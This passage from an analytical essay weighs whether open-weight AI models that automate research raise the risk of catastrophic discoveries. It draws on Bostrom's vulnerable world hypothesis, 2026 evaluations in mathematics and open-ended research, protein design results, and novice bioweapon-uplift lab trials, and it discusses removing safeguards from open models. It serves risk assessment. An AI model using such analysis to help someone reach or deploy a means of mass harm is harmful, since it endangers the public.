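This difference matters because users choose what a research-automating model works on. A malicious holder could keep the model working on the rough part for as long as they could pay for the computing, without having to interest a funder or a colleague. Careful researchers could use the same clue to avoid the danger entirely while giving up only 0.1 per cent of inventions. The total number of draws is therefore a poor measure of the danger from either group.

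Clues can mislead even experts. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Some years earlier, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Both Bostrom and Nielsen remark that it was fortunate the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere. Clues are presumably even weaker for basic science. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* observes that if nuclear war killed billions, quantum mechanics would have turned out to be a black ball, and that no one could have foreseen this when physicists were developing the theory.

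Bostrom also imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in a 1955 essay, quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), that technologies and their underlying sciences are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the objectionable ones. He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade".

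Nielsen doubts that anyone can separate safe understanding from dangerous understanding, which is a reason to expect strings of this kind. He argues that people who learn to control something in order to improve it can very often use the same control to make it worse. His example from AI is Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. The developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model is very poor at generating viruses that infect people. But they released it openly, and Nielsen thinks further training could almost certainly undo the precaution. That training would also have legitimate uses, since gene therapies use modified viruses to reach human cells.

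He admits that the argument is a rule of thumb. Nuclear weapons, for instance, did not come from taking something helpful and adjusting it in a harmful direction. He thinks whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm is an empirical question about the universe, and that so far the good and the harm have been thoroughly mixed. If he is right, someone using a research model for a harmless goal may still discover something dangerous, and a developer cannot make the model safe just by leaving certain topics out of its training.

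The third change is to the shape of the urn, which Bostrom calls "highly tubular" because some technologies have to come before others. No society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. This should slow automated research, since a model cannot reach a ball deep in the tube until someone has removed those in front, and removing some of them will take slow laboratory work. However, the model's holder doesn't have to remove them himself. A malicious search could fail for years and then succeed because an unrelated group published the missing step.

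Finally, Bostrom replaces the single hand reaching into the urn with "a throng of scuffling prospectors" in search of gold, glory and citations. He thinks that most sciences have neither the culture nor the institutions to hold back a dangerous result, and that scientists earn credit for making every discovery as fast as possible and sharing it with everyone. A released model would add searchers, including some outside any profession or institution, but they would contribute less than their number suggests because they would share the model's weaknesses.

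### Whether destruction is getting easier

Because a count of safe inventions is such weak evidence, a direct measure of how much harm small groups can do would be useful. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post responding to Bostrom's paper before its journal publication, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) says he knows of no data series showing that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, though people often warn of such trends.

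He quotes two people in support. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

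This is evidence against the idea that technology has been steadily arming lone attackers. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a black ball would appear in the data as a jump. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, nobody in 1933 could have predicted that from a graph of past weapons. Cost figures can also be misleading. One reader replied to Hanson that thieves do not pay for the development of the weapons they steal. Similarly, someone who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing towards its training.

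Nielsen disagrees with Hanson about the recent past. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he says weapons of the kind Aum Shinrikyo wanted are probably far easier to develop now than in the 1980s and 1990s. But this is a judgement about feasibility, and he doesn't offer the sort of data series Hanson asks for.

Hanson also objects to reasoning from extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he suspects that unlikely disasters similarly make bad policy. Too little government could ruin civilization in some scenarios and too much could in others, and it may be very hard to weigh the two kinds against each other. This is a fair warning about using the hypothesis to justify a policy, but it isn't a reason to think the hypothesis is false.

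### Recipes for ruin that nobody may find

Nielsen defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, inexpensive and easy-to-follow recipe that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. The term is narrower than Bostrom's "black ball" because it corresponds to his Type-1 vulnerability and leaves out technologies that only a state could use.

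Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population might do nothing to another that already had immunity. Long-range nuclear missiles would be less dangerous if an effective shield had come before them. Nielsen's earlier notes give the example of fire, which is much easier to live with where there are fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building codes. So a ball has no fixed colour, and whether the urn contains a black one is not quite a well-formed question. This is one reason to ask, as Nielsen proposes, how vulnerable the world is at a particular time, since the answer can change with its defences and institutions.

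Nielsen also questions the words "at some point" in the hypothesis. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out." That would follow if people were steadily emptying a finite urn, but the number of possible designs grows explosively with the number of parts. There are more than 17 trillion ways to choose just 10 components from a list of 100, even before counting the ways to put them together. Nielsen concludes that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long and hard people search, so a black ball could exist and never be drawn.

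Bostrom's looser statement of the hypothesis, that the urn contains at least one black ball, is weaker than his formal one, which says that civilization will attain the dangerous capabilities. Getting from the first to the second requires an argument that people will reach a black ball. There are some grounds for thinking they will. A dangerous technology may come in thousands of variants, and finding any one of them would be enough. A recipe simple enough for amateurs to follow may also be simple enough to find. And people look for effects they want rather than trying designs at random. Nielsen expects people to find recipes for ruin if discovery continues under present institutions. But he thinks the outcome depends on which ideas and institutions guide the search, and he rejects the view that technology follows a nearly inevitable course.

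One can also question the condition that technological development continues. Bostrom thinks a general halt is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe. But people could leave particular branches alone while development continued elsewhere. In 1950 Leo Szilard proposed thermonuclear bombs salted with cobalt and calculated that a small number could make the world uninhabitable. Nielsen doubts that they would be so destructive, but as far as he knows nobody has built one.

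*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply by the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković, argues that the condition is ambiguous in this way. The reply was accepted by *Global Policy*, which published Bostrom's article. Ćirković says that earlier replies there and elsewhere discussed Bostrom's policy suggestions but largely neglected the process of invention. In his view, Bostrom treats that process as essentially random and then proposes to police the results. Ćirković would rather find the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there. He wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies, including how each depends on others, before anyone increases oversight or curbs a line of research.

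Ćirković compares mapping technology to repairing a car. A car has tens of thousands of parts, and its owner may have no idea which one has failed, but a good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and where faults tend to occur. Ćirković thinks technology must always be mappable in a similar way, because engineers develop it through steps they can state and justify, usually by reference to neighbouring technologies. He points to "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics allows and people might plausibly build later, and to methods that rank technologies by combining expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations. One group has applied such a method to the aerospace industry.

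One objection is that the space is too complicated to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted is probably only tenuously connected to present knowledge. Ćirković replies with a list of experts who wrongly declared something impossible, including Auguste Comte, who said nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. He puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. But these mistakes also count against his proposal, because experts who misjudge what is possible will draw bad maps. The mechanic is also looking at a machine that somebody designed and built, whereas the most important parts of this map would show things nobody has made.

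A good map would also be dangerous to publish. According to Nielsen, the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way of making a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee printed the remark in a 1974 book, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own, though neither had the fissile material. Learning that a simple design existed had been enough to start them looking, and a malicious person with a model that automates research could use a map in the same way. Still, Ćirković is right that restrictions work better when people know roughly where the danger lies. A partial map of a few worrying fields, shown only to some people, seems more achievable than a complete one.

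### Which invention comes first

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts for the sake of argument that there are black balls and still defends rapid, unrestricted research. Its main point is that some inventions are antidotes to others. Cheap, effective vaccines or better protective equipment could neutralize a biological weapon, and if they came first, the weapon would not create a vulnerability. The essay argues that when every black ball has at least one antidote, having many people draw at once is safer, because a black ball and its antidote may then come out together.

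Drawing several balls at a time gives only a small advantage. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time at random, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, this happens about 45 per cent of the time. One antidote per black ball is also far too few. With ten black balls and a separate antidote for each, drawn singly, the chance that every antidote comes out before its black ball is 1 in 1,024. With nine antidotes for each black ball, the chance that at least one comes out in time for every black ball is still only about 35 per cent.

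The essay's argument about speed is stronger. If a black ball comes out first, faster research shortens the wait for an antidote. Suppose that each year of waiting carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total chance would be about 40 per cent over ten years and 23 per cent over five. But the gain would disappear if the same research doubled the yearly danger, for instance by making the weapon easier to build. It would also disappear if people took as long as before to produce and distribute the antidote.

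All of this assumes that antidotes exist. Bostrom allows that there may be no protective technology against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, in which case the world would stay vulnerable permanently. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against, whatever other technologies people have. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be an example, though he finds it implausible. He is more worried about self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings. If a dominant recipe exists, faster research would only bring the danger sooner.

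Whether cheap research raises the danger therefore depends on how much it speeds up dangerous discoveries compared with protective ones. The second of the argument's seven claims, that cheap research raises the rate at which people draw balls, is not enough to show that it does. If a dangerous discovery arrives at random at an average rate of a per year, and the defence against it at a rate of b, the dangerous discovery comes first with probability a ÷ (a + b). If b is four times a, that probability is 20 per cent. If automated research made both ten times faster, the probability would still be 20 per cent, although both would tend to arrive sooner. If it made dangerous discoveries ten times faster and defences only twice as fast, the probability would rise to about 56 per cent. If it instead made defences ten times faster and dangerous discoveries twice as fast, the probability would fall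 to about 5 per cent.

Which of these is closest to the truth will vary by field. Automated research may help software defences as much as it helps attacks on them. A vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics after it is designed, so automated research may speed up vaccines much less. Attackers also need materials and practical skill, and if those are hard to get, automated research may not speed up attacks much either.

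## Estimating what a holder could discover

The earlier calculations used a round 1 per cent for s, the yearly chance that a malicious holder finds a means of mass destruction and succeeds with it. Nobody has measured s or could do so safely. But it depends partly on how well AI models do research in general, which several groups tested on harmless problems during 2026. All the AI agents in the results below ran on closed models, so the results are better evidence of what holders of open models may be able to do later than of what they can do now.

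### Mathematics

The clearest numbers come from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The test uses problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered both important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. To score, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

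Epoch ran five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's total rose to five after further, less systematic attempts with bigger budgets. The computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000.

Astra solved one problem on all six attempts and another on all four. It solved three more on some attempts but not others, and failed all 172 attempts at the remaining 63. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have been spread over about 13 problems instead of five. This fits the earlier point that people who use the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. A thousand holders who used Astra on one of those 63 problems might achieve no more than the first few did.

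A holder could discover more than a low score on this test may suggest. Bloom chose hard problems, whereas a malicious holder can try many goals and pursue whichever is easiest. The holder also does not need a formal proof, which can take enormous work to write. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The problems have also been solved quickly outside Epoch's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

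On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a closed model that it has neither published nor named. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and kept the results it judged significant, which form 372 groups of related papers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

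Mathematicians have not yet verified most of this work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a Lean proof. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but also expects errors, some possibly serious. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

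A correct result is of little use to someone who cannot recognize it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. An amateur with thousands of pages of model output on a dangerous subject would have the same trouble and could hardly ask an expert for help.

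The kind of originality a discovery requires also affects whether a holder could make it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an internal version of Astra. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of them combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, and that several recent AI breakthroughs have also combined ideas from the existing literature. If dangerous discoveries follow the same pattern, present models are more likely to find a black ball whose parts are already in print than one that depends on new fundamental science. This is only limited reassurance, because the literature is large and nobody has compared most of it with the rest.

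### Open-ended questions

Most research starts with a question vaguer than a mathematical conjecture, which specifies exactly what to prove, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can handle such questions, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data.

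An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model credit, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, because nine of the 11 who gave a prediction in advance had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the agents lacked judgement. They proposed ideas similar to those of the human authors, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized, but the agents added caveats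 to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also left more than half of their credit unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, also a closed model, went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The result suggests that a malicious holder's skill still matters a great deal. Someone who knows a field could tell the agent to persist with a promising idea after a bad first test, and could let it do weeks of programming and analysis. Without that knowledge, a holder would probably get a detailed record of a failed project. So s must vary widely among holders, and at present most of the danger would come from competent researchers who want to do harm, who are presumably very rare.

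### Biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, its closed model, had discovered a new enzyme system in the genes of viruses. The company's biologists had asked it to find interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company suspected it had found a new mechanism for editing genes.

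Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre worries Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

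By Anthropic's account, its agents found in less than a day something that specialists had also considered worth years of study. Mestre's suspicion, if correct, would make the episode poor evidence that Claude can discover anything by itself, and nobody outside the company can tell who is right from what it has published. Anthropic has not found out what the system does in a living cell, and experiments will be needed to learn whether it edits genes. No peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

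Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, a common early step in developing a drug. Anthropic's staff gave the models no scientific guidance after the initial instructions. Two outside firms made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them (about 27 per cent) bound to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15. Anthropic gives 10 to 15 per cent as the typical rate. Anthropic is reporting on its own models, but the independent laboratory work makes this result much stronger evidence than the enzyme claim.

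The models used specialist protein-design programs that were already publicly available, and they had up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips when they worked on all the targets together. Testing the designs in a laboratory still took weeks, and finding a protein that binds is only the start of developing a drug.

### Why some fields move faster, and which black balls are within reach

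A model makes progress by trying something, finding out whether it worked and trying again. If each check takes one minute, an agent can make over 4,000 attempts one after another in 72 hours. If each check is a laboratory experiment that takes three weeks, the agent gets about 17 rounds in a year. A laboratory can test many designs at once, as these firms did, but the agent cannot learn from the results until they come back. Developers can also use automatic checks during training by rewarding a model for answers that pass, which makes it better at the kinds of problem that computers can check.

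Software and cryptography share this advantage with mathematics, because a program can often show within seconds whether an attack works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) mentions in a blog post, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that Anthropic spent $100,000 using Mythos Preview to search for cryptographic weaknesses and found some. A holder is therefore more likely to discover dangerous software than a dangerous material or organism.

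Such a discovery could do great harm, but a software attack would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation only if its damage lasted long after engineers had fixed the flaw. That could happen if the attack destroyed equipment on which food or power depends, but damage that people can repair in weeks would fall far short. The discoveries that are easiest to make with present models are therefore not the ones most likely to be black balls.

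A physical weapon usually has to be tested before anyone can rely on it. Automated research can reduce the number of tests needed. If it raises the share of successful designs from 12 to 35 per cent, the rate Mythos Preview achieved when it worked on one target at a time, the average number of tests per success falls from about eight to about three. But someone still has to do those tests, which requires materials and equipment and risks discovery.

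The need for a laboratory may offer the least protection against the worst black balls, because a technology that is very easy to use will often be easy to test. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, anyone who guessed how to make the bomb could have tried it at home. The slow pace of experimental science is a good reason to expect fewer dangerous discoveries overall, but it doesn't justify expecting none that are easy to test.

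OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts together, far faster than specialists could read them. In another field, a careless holder who meant no harm could similarly publish hundreds of results before anyone noticed that one was dangerous.

### What open models can do

No published 2026 test appears to cover the leading open-weight models on research problems like these. Those models include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. This may be partly because of how evaluators choose which models to test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that, for a related set of open problems, Epoch typically tests the main releases of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and others at its discretion.

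Any estimate for open models has to come from closed models, which they trail by some months. Four of Epoch's five closed models solved none of the 68 problems, and a reasonable guess is that today's open models would also solve none or very few on the same budget. A score of zero would not prove that a model can't solve these problems, because a model with a 4 per cent chance of solving each one would still fail all 68 about 6 per cent of the time.

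Replacing this guess with a measurement would be cheap. Epoch has published the code for its test, and running Astra through all 68 problems cost roughly $20,000. A developer could afford to run the test before releasing a large model, and a government could certainly afford to run it before restricting one.

### The hardware

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters is far too large for any home computer, so it is a useful example for working out who can be a holder. Stored at four bits per parameter, a common way of compressing a model, it takes up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 chip has 80 billion bytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill 18 chips. The model also needs working memory, so a realistic minimum is three servers of eight chips each, or 24 chips. At eight bits per parameter, which loses less accuracy, it would need about 40 chips.

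These costs are estimates based on assumed round prices. At $3 an hour per chip, renting 24 chips costs $72 an hour, or about $10,400 for six days and $630,000 for a year. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost $720,000, not including servers, electricity and staff. Few individuals would buy such a system, but a small company or a well-funded group could, and many more people could rent one for a week.

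Most users would not need to rent the chips themselves. A hosting company can run one copy of an open model for thousands of customers and charge each for the text the model reads and writes. These customers are holders too, as long as the company lets them choose their own research. But the host can refuse requests or close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. Someone who wants to run a copy with its safeguards removed, and with no one else filtering the requests, would need to control the machines or find a host willing to run it.

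Smaller models would remove most of these obstacles. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. At four bits per parameter, a distilled model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a single good graphics card and millions of people could run it. But nobody has shown that such a model can do original research, and most of the large closed models in Epoch's test solved nothing. For now, distillation probably lets many people run a model but very few of them make discoveries with it.

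### The price of a serious attempt

The published cost of a success can be misleading because it leaves out failed attempts. Astra's successful attempts on the Erdős problems cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but Epoch also paid for the failures. Willison points out that OpenAI, which claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten solutions in August, did not disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. The table therefore includes the cost of failures where the sources give it.

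| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| One successful attempt on an Erdős problem (Epoch AI) | $47 to $1,384 |
| Six days on an open-ended question (Kirgis and colleagues) | Under $1,500 for the model, plus computing for experiments |
| Each Erdős problem solved in the benchmark run, with failures | About $10,000 |
| Each Erdős problem solved across all attempts, with failures | Over $44,000 |
| Search for cryptographic weaknesses (Willison) | $100,000 |
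| Computing for proteins against many targets (Anthropic) | Up to $37,500 at the assumed $3 an hour, without laboratory work |

The two figures for each solved problem come from dividing Epoch's totals. Together, the rows suggest that a serious attempt at a significant discovery costs somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000 in computing. Open models may be cheaper to run than the closed ones in the table, but they would probably fail more often. Some projects cost far more. Two mathematicians allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and then used about $15 million of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI denies the allegations.

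### How many holders

No source gives the number of people who could make a serious attempt at a discovery with a very large open model today, but 10,000 to 100,000 seems a reasonable guess. They would need money, enough skill to direct the work and the ability to recognize a result. For a sense of scale, OpenAI has a programme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best models. Only some such researchers could find tens of thousands of dollars for a project of their own choosing, though others could work through a laboratory or company that pays. Counting every customer of a hosting company could raise the estimate to a million or more, but most of those people would be much less likely to discover anything.

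In the earlier table, the chance of at least one success in ten years among 10,000 to 100,000 holders is about 0.1 to 1 per cent if s is 1 per cent a year, and about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent if s is 0.1 per cent a year. The 2026 results give no reason to think s is as high as 1 per cent for the open models now available, but they cannot rule it out, because they include neither an open model nor a dangerous goal.

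The number of holders could rise much faster than the number of trained scientists. If the price of a serious attempt fell from $50,000 to $500, most researchers and many amateurs could afford one. If models also learned to judge which ideas deserve more work, a skill that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, amateurs would no longer need that skill themselves.

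## Estimating how hard a discovery would be to use, and who would use it

A holder who finds a dangerous technology still has to make it work, so s in the earlier formula is the chance of finding a means of mass destruction multiplied by the chance of making it work. If a malicious holder had a 10 per cent chance of each in a given year, s would be 1 per cent. If anyone could use the technology, s would be 10 per cent. The mathematical and scientific results of 2026 help estimate the chance of finding such a technology. Evidence about how hard it would be to use comes mainly from biology, where researchers have watched novices try to do the work, and from the record of people who wanted to kill on a large scale.

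### From an idea to mass harm

To build a physical weapon, someone has to get the materials, find equipment and a place to use it, and learn the practical skills that the instructions leave out. They have to test the result, because a design that looks right may fail, and then deliver it in a way that harms many people. They have to do all this without a supplier, neighbour or accomplice alerting the police.

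The main obstacle varies with the technology. For nuclear weapons it is obtaining fissile material, whereas Aum Shinrikyo already had its poison and still killed far fewer people than it could have.

Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the chances multiply when every step has to succeed. Seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each give about a 0.8 per cent chance overall, and making one step certain would only double that to about 1.6 per cent. She thinks AI helps a good deal with research and planning but much less with the physical steps, so an unskilled person would still almost certainly fail.

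This calculation allows one attempt at each step. Someone who could try each step up to three times would have an 87.5 per cent chance of completing each one and about a 39 per cent chance of completing them all. A patient, well-funded group could therefore do far better than Olvera's figure, as long as its failures did not injure its members, use up scarce materials or attract attention.

Repeated attempts also take time, which increases the risk of getting caught. If the authorities had a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a project, a two-year project would have a 29 per cent chance of escaping notice and a one-year project 54 per cent. A model that saved time could therefore help an attacker considerably, even if it taught them only what they could have learned alone.

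### The novice trial

By early 2025, AI models scored very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unknown whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, and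 could attempt each as often as they liked.

The researchers gave all participants safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no scientific instruction. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

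The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the result does not show that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The AI group had somewhat higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, though this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

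Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes both a moderate reduction in success and a substantial increase, and the model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that the true effect is positive. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

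The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for beginners, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

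Even modest help could matter if it applied at every stage. Raising the chance of success at each of Olvera's seven steps from 50 to 71 per cent, an improvement of 1.42 times, would raise the overall chance from 0.8 to about 9 per cent. However, the trial showed no sign of gains multiplying in this way. The estimated improvement for completing the three core tasks together was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial also left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project.

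### Newer models and more capable users

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and a later analysis suggests that their mistakes were part of the problem. One stage required no practical skill, because participants only had to choose the right ingredients before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

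In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several ingredients and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right ingredients and a suitable method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41 per cent of that smaller number.

The 41 per cent is probably too high for beginners in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or capable in the lab. Still, bad advice evidently stopped some participants before their lack of skill could have stopped them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, while the 2025 models performed much less well on badly worded questions. They expect that a trial with newer models could show a larger benefit.

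Another reason to expect more from newer models is that beginners used the old ones poorly. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a set of difficult virology troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI help scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Some of the gap between the assisted novices and the models alone may reflect better models, but some must come from people asking the wrong questions or failing to recognize a good answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, says the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert would catch more of those errors than a novice.

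How much AI helps people with biology tasks on a computer is also a poor guide to how much it helps them in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. That is far above the 1.4 times estimated for laboratory work, and the two gains are measured on different scales.

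No completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. The closest thing to one is a small test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI developer Reflection published in November 2026. Novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or the open model Kimi K3. Assessors checked the plans against 14 requirements. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

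That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the company says the study is not statistically significant. The study also compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much better either is than no model. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, although Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

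None of these trials tested well-resourced threat actors, who may matter most. In June 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help such actors. This is a company's assessment of its own model rather than a controlled trial, but it doesn't conflict with the novice results, because a group with trained staff, equipment and money has already overcome many of the obstacles that stop a novice. A model that solves one difficult problem may help such a group more than tutoring helps a novice.

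### Whether the old obstacles will last

An essay in Breakthrough Journal makes a general case for scepticism. Its two authors have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic predictions, and they say that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. They want anyone who predicts a catastrophe to explain how it would happen in a world where technologies develop and spread slowly, rather than in the "frictionless environments of spreadsheets". But they accept that criminals, governments and other groups could do terrible damage with AI.

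They illustrate the point with a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction. By their account, RAND judged extinction by nuclear war implausible because there are too few warheads, but thought AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to cause it. They ask why an AI able to commandeer industry for one purpose could not use it to build more warheads. They also argue that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people without causing it. Bostrom's threshold is also well short of extinction.

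The demand for a complete path to disaster is reasonable when somebody proposes a particular weapon, but it is harder to meet for a technology that nobody has discovered. Past technologies that were hard to use don't show that all future ones will be. A black ball of the "easy nukes" kind is dangerous because it lacks the usual obstacles to use.

For known technologies, lack of practical skill is one of the most important obstacles to use. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. Instructions have been published for decades, so if the obstacle is skill, a model that finds them faster changes little.

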